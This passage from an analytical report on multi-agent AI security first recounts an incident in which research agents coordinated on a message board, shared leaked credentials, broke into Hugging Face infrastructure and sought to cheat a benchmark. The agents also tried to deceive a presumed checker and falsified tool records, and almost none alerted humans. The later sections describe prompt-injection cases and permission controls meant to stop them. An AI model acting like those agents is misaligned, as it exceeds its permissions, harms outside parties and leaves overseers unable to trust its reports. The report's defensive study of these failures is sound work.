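The agents were therefore close to interchangeable, but neither report establishes that they all had identical tools.

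The agents also shared credentials that OpenAI had never given them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where any agent that read the board could use them. When agents share a board like this one, access that one agent gains can become available to all of them, unlike in Design A, where the copies don't communicate.

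The formula for a parallel system then favours the attackers. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a login. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Many agents with few permissions each can therefore be dangerous once they pool what they find.

Posting a login for another agent has much the same effect as granting that agent a new permission, although it doesn't change the agent's settings. The recipient doesn't need to be running at the time. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

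### How near-copies divided the work

METR found that the agents divided the work among themselves. The agent that started the board later handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Such a handover between copies would help in the invoice office, but here it let unwanted work continue.

The newcomer became an orchestrator that nobody had appointed. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the newcomer. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators emerged and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

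METR attributes the newcomer's position to its assignments and describes no special permissions. This supports the theory that an orchestrator's power comes from the agents it can direct. It also means that using identical agents prevents an orchestrator from emerging only if the agents cannot communicate.

But the coordinators' influence was limited. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Only 25 gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason, while 97 were seeking information about the program that scored their tasks. Language models classified the reasons and METR didn't check the results carefully, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a shared goal mattered more than orders.

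The agents also invented rules for working together, such as naming an owner for each shared resource and letting agents veto each other's plans. One agent asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. No software enforced these rules, so they worked only when agents followed them.

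Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but the loss of the coordinators may not be the reason, because many ordinary members stopped too and the remaining agents had found little of use at Hugging Face.

### What the agents had in common

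A common-cause failure explains much of the incident. Agents on almost the same model faced the same kind of obstacle, and many responded by looking for a way to cheat. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from this group.

Their training also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI later found that some of its models, including this one, had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, even when the official collaboration tool was off.

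The agents also made the same mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that a second check would examine their records to see how they had obtained the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and METR believes that the answers would have passed. The idea of a second check came from the paper describing ExploitGym, and agents repeated it to newcomers. The incident can't show how much of the error came from similar agents reading the same paper and how much spread through messages, as the planted notice did in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

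Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. METR searched the transcripts and found no more than six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Relying on one copy of an agent to report another is therefore unlikely to work well.

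Running some agents on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not prevent the attack either, because those agents also took part. This is weak evidence against using different models, because OpenAI made both models and both ran with reduced safeguards.

It is also hard to say what specialised agents would have done. They could not have used this board without access to the shared store, but neither could identical agents. OpenAI's planned security changes restrict networks and shared services, so they address the channel rather than the similarity of the agents.

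The incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary business agents would behave this way. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that the test conditions strongly affected the agents' behaviour.

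### Disobeyed roles and withheld information

Single incidents can't show which failures are common, so researchers collect traces, which are records of what agents wrote and did during a task. Cemri and colleagues built the best-known collection, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of results.

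Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe how Cemri and colleagues developed the categories from 150 traces with the help of expert annotators. The annotators' agreement, measured by a statistic called κ (kappa), was 0.88. If p is the share of labels on which annotators agree and c is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For example, if the human annotators would agree on half of the labels by chance, a κ of 0.88 means that they agreed on 94%. A language model labelled the full collection, so their agreement does not directly measure the accuracy of the model's labels.

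*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to its own investigative agents and reports the following rates, which may differ from those in MAST's collection.

| Failure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Ignores the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| Approves a wrong result | 9.1% |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Goes ahead without asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Stops too early | 6.2% |
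| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| Withholds information | 0.8% |

Agents ignored the task's instructions about eight times as often as they acted outside their roles. This suggests that, when nobody is attacking the system, unclear tasks and poor checking should concern a company more than specialists taking over each other's work. But the rates don't reflect how much harm each failure causes, and a records agent that starts making payments is a much more serious problem than one that stops too early.

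Withheld information is also hard to detect. An annotator can see that an agent repeated a step, but to notice that it left something out, the annotator has to know what information the agent had. The true rate could therefore be higher than 0.8%.

MAST's systems also differ from an office with divided data because, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, their agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. If every agent can read the same files, one that fails to pass on information may do little damage. In Design B, no other agent can supply a detail that the records agent leaves out.

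The 2026 study proposes a successor taxonomy, A²-Failures, for agents that keep private information and act for different people or organisations ("principals"). It compares each failure with the nearest one in MAST. Some failures occur in both settings, and others become more acute when the agents have separate principals. A third group has no equivalent in MAST because these failures can occur only with private information, separate principals or a sandbox.

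Withholding information can be a failure in one setting and correct in another. If a supplier's agent asks the company's records agent what a competitor charges, for example, the company wants its agent to refuse. Three of MAST's failures, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, have no counterpart in A²-Failures because they assume a shared process. Design B falls between the two settings, since its specialists hold separate data but all work for one company, so neither taxonomy can provide its failure rates.

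### The limits of incident evidence

To compare the risk of two designs, a company needs to know how many incidents each has had and how many systems of each kind are in use. Suppose reporters find eight incidents in specialised systems and two in interchangeable ones. If companies run 800 specialised systems and 100 interchangeable ones, the rates are 1% and 2%, so the design with fewer reported incidents is riskier. Nobody publishes such totals for multi-agent systems, and investigators rarely examine systems that work well.

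Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who discovers it and whether they have a reason to disclose it. Agents at OpenAI were using a message board in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. The public learned of the agents' actions only after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July and OpenAI linked it to its agents. If the agents had exchanged messages without harming another company, outsiders might never have found out.

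Even a detailed investigation depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from its report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that, while editing, it kept in mind that developers might stop inviting outside investigators. On the day both reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

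The evidence has gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, and only six days at OpenAI, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, so their accounts may be too charitable. Around 7% of the transcripts also contained tool records that the agents had falsified, though METR saw only small tests of this.

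The two reports also emphasise different motives. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers, while METR concludes that most agents were trying to understand the scoring. However, METR classified only about 60% of the sampled agents as mainly seeking information about the scoring, and 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records.

A demonstration like AppOmni's avoids some of these problems, because the tester controls the setup and knows what caused the result. But the tester also chooses the permissions, places the text and makes sure the right person triggers it. An attacker would have to wait for an administrator to process the ticket and might fail many times first. AppOmni reports no attacks on ServiceNow customers, so its demonstration can't show how likely one is.

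Outside researchers could learn more if they could repeat an incident under controlled conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wants for this, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. With that access, researchers could rerun the July test in a sealed environment, once with identical agents and once with the tools divided among the agents. They could also run each version with and without a shared message board, to separate the effect of similarity from the effect of communication.

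## Tests of permission controls between agents

As the Now Assist attack showed, dividing tools between agents gives little protection if one agent can get another to act for it. Hiding which model each subagent runs on, as Mao and colleagues did in TrustFork, changes only which agents the orchestrator trusts. Researchers and vendors have proposed firmer controls, which software enforces:

- check every tool call outside the model;
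- let authority only shrink as one agent passes it to another;
- keep the model that reads untrusted text apart from the model that chooses actions;
- put agents in separate teams that cannot call each other.

### Checking each payment request

Hiding the payment tool from most agents does not settle which accounts the remaining agent may pay. Mellafe Zuvic, who found that three common toolkits leave this second question to the developer, also built a program to answer it. ScopeGate sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model. When the payments agent in Design B asks to pay an invoice, ScopeGate does the following:

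1. It looks up the tool in the company's policy and refuses any tool that isn't there.
2. It compares the account number with a list of approved accounts.
3. It checks that the sum is a real number between zero and a fixed ceiling.
4. It checks that the surrounding software has supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request for the same payment.
5. It refuses the request if any check fails or causes an error, and otherwise runs the tool.

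The list blocks the payment however the attacker misled the payments agent. Even if a false invoice passed through three other agents first, the thief's account is still not on the list. This holds only if no model can change the list, for instance by updating it from suppliers' emails.

ScopeGate refused all 48 disguised or malformed requests in a fixed test. The same test had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as a sum. A language model then had 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and could read the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised requests, and none succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate requests in a separate test, but ten trials are too few to rule out a wrongful refusal rate as high as 26%. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests, and an outside attacker might think of attacks that the tests did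 not include.

The check is most useful when the company uses cheaper models. In a related measurement by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 cheap models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

### Following a request from agent to agent

ScopeGate examines the request but not its history. Surapani and colleagues argue that the software should also check records of who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from. SEAgent, the system presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the record of where content came from. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever the agents decide.

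SEAgent labels every tool, agent and database, for instance by how sensitive a tool is and whether its output comes from a trusted source. During a task, it builds a graph of what has passed between them. Before a tool runs, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.

In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs an outside developer's web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is trustworthy and allowed to use the lock, so without protection it opens the door. SEAgent traces the request back to the unverified search agent and keeps the door shut.

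The main measurements come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office-style tasks with hostile instructions planted in the tool results, and API-Bank tests whether agents make the right tool calls.

| Test | No protection | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | 39.1% | 0% |
| API-Bank, correct calls, one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| API-Bank, correct calls, two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
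| API-Bank, correct calls, three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| API-Bank with SEAgent's memory component, correct calls on average | 73.0% | 68.3% |
| The same, tokens per one-tool task | 3,559 | 4,811 |
| The same, time per one-tool task | 1.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

The memory component, which decides what an agent may carry over from earlier conversations, accounts for most of the extra time and tokens. Checking the rules took less than 0.01 seconds in a separate test.

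These are good results for single agents, but there is little evidence on multi-agent systems beyond the smart-lock attack and one test by Ji and colleagues. In that test, SEAgent raised overall success from 72.0% to 74.2% on travel tasks with nine agents, and from 52.5% to 63.1% on mortgage tasks with five. The access rules were switched off, so the test did not measure how much they hinder a team's work.

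The attack figures and the task figures also come from different benchmarks. Ji and colleagues do not report how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the rules would block. In the invoice office, the rules could block many legitimate tasks. One rule forbids any path from an unverified outside source, such as a supplier's email, to a sensitive tool that changes something, such as the payment tool. SEAgent would therefore block payment of every invoice, including genuine ones. The company could change the rule's action from "deny" to "ask", so that a person approves each payment. But SEAgent also lets that person choose "always allow this pattern", which could let a later malicious invoice be paid without approval.

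### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

Another way to limit the payments agent is to give it authority for one task at a time. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that attaches a grant to each agent. The grant lists the agent's purpose, the kinds of data it may carry (L), the operations it may perform (O), the destinations it may send to (S), and how many further times the authority may pass to another agent (d). An agent may give a child grant to another only if

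L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent and d_child < d_parent

and the child's purpose falls within the parent's. In the invoice office, the accountant's request would first produce a grant for the orchestrator that covers today's invoices and the approved accounts. The orchestrator would then give the payments agent a grant to pay one supplier, with d = 0 so that it cannot pass the authority on. If the accountant cancels the task, the monitor revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant that descends from it, so an agent that wakes up late cannot still pay.

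Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a monitor on 45 attacked cases across five kinds of office work. One open model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and another in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In 90 longer conversations, leakage fell from 84% to 20% and the agents still completed all their tasks.

Common frameworks offer few permission controls between agents by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) set out eight requirements and checked LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, against them. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. The table shows what MCP's authorisation rules provide.

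| Requirement | In the invoice office | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | A payment request shows which person's instruction it came from | Partial, but not between agents |
| Shrinking authority | A subagent never gets more than the orchestrator's task allows | No |
| Credentials bound to one agent | A stolen payment credential fails in another agent's hands | Partial |
| Short-lived credentials | Permission to pay runs out soon after the task | Yes |
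| Rotation of keys | The company replaces keys automatically | Partial |
| Revocation that spreads | Cancelling a task also stops its subagents | Partial |
| Complete audit record | Nobody can alter the log of payments unnoticed | No |
| Decisions outside the model | Software approves payments, whatever an agent writes | Partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph, but they only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification of MCP. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for the same problem. But their finding for LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

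The researchers' own broker issues a new, narrower token at each delegation and binds it to the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised subagent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed around one broad credential. The researchers chose the figure of 8,100 when they built the simulation, so the ratio does not apply to a real company. The subagent's reach depended on its task rather than the size of the system, and that finding does carry over. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

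Shrinking authority stops a captured subagent from widening its own permissions, but it protects less against a misled orchestrator. If the inbox agent reports a convincing false invoice, the orchestrator can issue a valid grant to pay it. Another drawback, shared with *CAPMAS*, is that Tran-Truong and colleagues' rule requires the orchestrator itself to hold the authority to pay. The scaffolding can reduce this danger by giving the orchestrator no payment tool.

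### Keeping the reader apart from the tools

An attacker's text does no harm if the model that chooses the actions never reads it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds an agent on this principle. Suppose the accountant asks a CaMeL agent to pay today's invoices:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that opens the inbox, extracts the supplier and the sum from each invoice, looks up the account in the company's records, and pays if the invoice matches an order.
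2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs to make sense of an email, a quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns the values.
3. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can apply a rule before any tool runs, such as that account numbers must come from the company's records.

A hostile email cannot add a step to the program, but it can change a value, and that may be enough for an attack to succeed. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask a CaMeL agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to that message, and the attacker got access. The accountant would make the same mistake by telling the agent to use the account number printed on the invoice.

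Securing each agent separately does not secure the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator's planning model never saw that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the message as its user's instruction and wrote a program that sent the email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, if the agents are flexible enough, any such hierarchy with an untrusted source is vulnerable to it for some request.

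Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. The planning model reads instructions from one channel and never receives the data in the other. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is more flexible than the checked values in Design B because a supplier's whole explanation can travel through the data channel.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialists under an orchestrator. They first compared this team with a single agent on harmless tasks, without any protection. Average success was 71.0% for the single agent and 71.7% for the team, so dividing the tools had no noticeable effect.

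Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded across five models, with 36.1% succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Applying CaMeL to each agent separately cut the average to 0.2%, or about nine of 4,745 attacks, all of which crossed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. The planted texts came from a benchmark for single agents, so attacks designed to target the handover between agents might have succeeded more often against separate CaMeL agents.

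On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator with four specialists, the success rate of separate CaMeL agents was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of unprotected ones, and multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If the records agent cannot find a supplier and returns a similar one instead, the program may continue without anyone noticing the substitution.

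Permission controls have much greater drawbacks for small models than for large ones. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests several defences on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. One defence, Progent, has the agent's own model write a policy that software then enforces. Another, also called CapLite, is the researchers' own design and uses fixed rules to decide what the agent may do.

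| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of CaMeL's programs would not run. CaMeL used about 3.3 times as many tokens as no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a similar increase for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, where CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens.

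CapLite scores zero by blocking any action whose recipient, amount or destination is missing from the user's request, unless the user confirms the action. The request "Pay today's invoices" contains no account or amount, so the accountant would have to confirm every payment.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on its interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can lose track of untrusted data when an email affects which branch of a program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already argued that CaMeL's restricted form of Python is hard to analyse, and proposed a simpler language designed for security.

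### Teams that cannot call each other

AppOmni advised ServiceNow customers to separate agents into teams. Ten discoverable agents form 90 ordered pairs in which the first could recruit the second. Splitting them into two teams of five reduces this to 40 pairs, all within a team.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter version. An agent may delegate to another only if a rule names both types of agent, and each rule limits the length of the delegation chain. The company would write a rule letting the orchestrator delegate to the payments agent, but none letting the inbox agent do so.

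There seems to be no published test of attacks on the same agents before and after they are split into teams, but the reachable-permissions calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose the company puts the inbox and records agents in one team and the payments and mail agents in another. If an orchestrator belongs to both teams and passes on whatever it receives, a captured inbox agent still reaches all four permissions. If the only link is an ordinary program that passes on checked values, the captured agent can read the inbox and the records but cannot send money or mail by itself.

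Which agents share a team matters as much as the number of teams. If the inbox and mail agents were on the same team, a captured inbox agent could again use two permissions, but these would let it send the company's private messages to an outsider.

Separate teams also need separate memory, because agents can direct each other through shared notes. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes shared memory as a high-risk channel.

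### Control of the permission service

All these controls move power from the agents to the person or program that manages the rules, and the permission service, like the orchestrator, can reach everything. In ScopeGate, the person who edits the approved accounts has this power. In DelegateGuard, the program that turns the accountant's request into the first grant has it, and the monitor will not correct a grant that is too broad. Anyone who obtains the secret key of Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can create a valid token for any agent.

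The broker is still easier to defend than the orchestrator. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is about 160 lines of code and makes its decisions without a language model, and suppliers cannot give it instructions by email. The advantage disappears if the company lets a model write the rules. When Xu and colleagues tested Progent with 15 models, its policies let attacks through on 14 of them, and within two model families more attacks got through with the larger models. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose SEAgent's labels, but people checked them.

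A breakdown of the permission service can also stop every agent that depends on it, because a secure service should refuse all requests when it breaks down. The four copies in Design A would fail together on about 0.1% of invoices if their failures were independent. If the permission service were unavailable for 1% of invoices, this share would rise to about 1.1%, and adding more copies could not bring it below 1%.

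### Harm that the rules allow

A fraudulent payment can pass every check. With a ceiling of $10,000 per payment, a captured agent could send 20 payments of $9,900 to an approved supplier that is complicit in the fraud. ScopeGate would allow each payment that came with its own key. A limit on the daily total would cap the loss, and matching each payment to an order would make the fraud harder.

Leaks are harder to limit. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, the mail agent has to write to suppliers, and its letter to one supplier could mention what the company pays another. A person or program would have to read the letter to catch this. The company could use fixed letters instead, but then the mail agent couldn't answer unusual questions.

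### A standby payments agent

Narrow permissions also make agents harder to replace. A spare payments agent in Design B is useless without permission to pay, and the company has to decide when to grant that permission.

| Arrangement | Agents that can normally pay | If the payments agent stops | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standby | 1 | Payments stop until someone repairs it | None |
| Standby with permanent permission | 2 | The standby takes over at once | An attacker can capture either agent |
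| Standby with permission only after a failure | 1 | Payments pause during the switch | An attacker who fakes a failure can move the permission |

Giving permission only after a failure seems to combine the advantages of the other two, but the switch has to happen in the right order:

1. Monitoring software outside the agents notices that the payments agent has stopped responding. It should not rely on a report from the standby or the orchestrator, since either might be under an attacker's control.
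2. The permission service revokes the first agent's token. Otherwise an agent that was merely slow could resume, and both would pay.
3. The software sets aside the invoice that the first agent was processing. If that invoice caused the failure, it would probably stop or capture the standby as well.
4. The service issues a new token to the standby. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, tokens are bound to one agent, so the standby cannot use the old one.
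5. The standby reads the bank's record of completed payments and reuses the original idempotency key for any payment still in doubt.

The standby's new permission must not be derived from the failed agent's. Under DelegateGuard's rule, revoking a permission also revokes every permission derived from it, so the standby would lose its authority in step 2. The orchestrator or the permission service must issue the new permission instead, and that component must still be working after the agent fails.

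Another weakness of a standby that runs all the time is that an attacker who captures it can wait for the payments agent to fail. The company can avoid this by starting the standby only when it needs one, with an empty history, as the meta-agent in *MA-Mesh* does. The switch then takes longer, but a ten-minute pause makes almost no difference for invoices due in 30 days. A system that has to respond within seconds may need a standby with permanent permission, despite the greater exposure.

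Lee and colleagues tested standby agents without an attacker, while the tests of permission controls focused on attackers. The invoice office needs a test that includes both standby agents and an attacker. Testers could stop the payments agent while hostile emails are waiting in the inbox, then count late payments, duplicate payments and payments to the wrong account.
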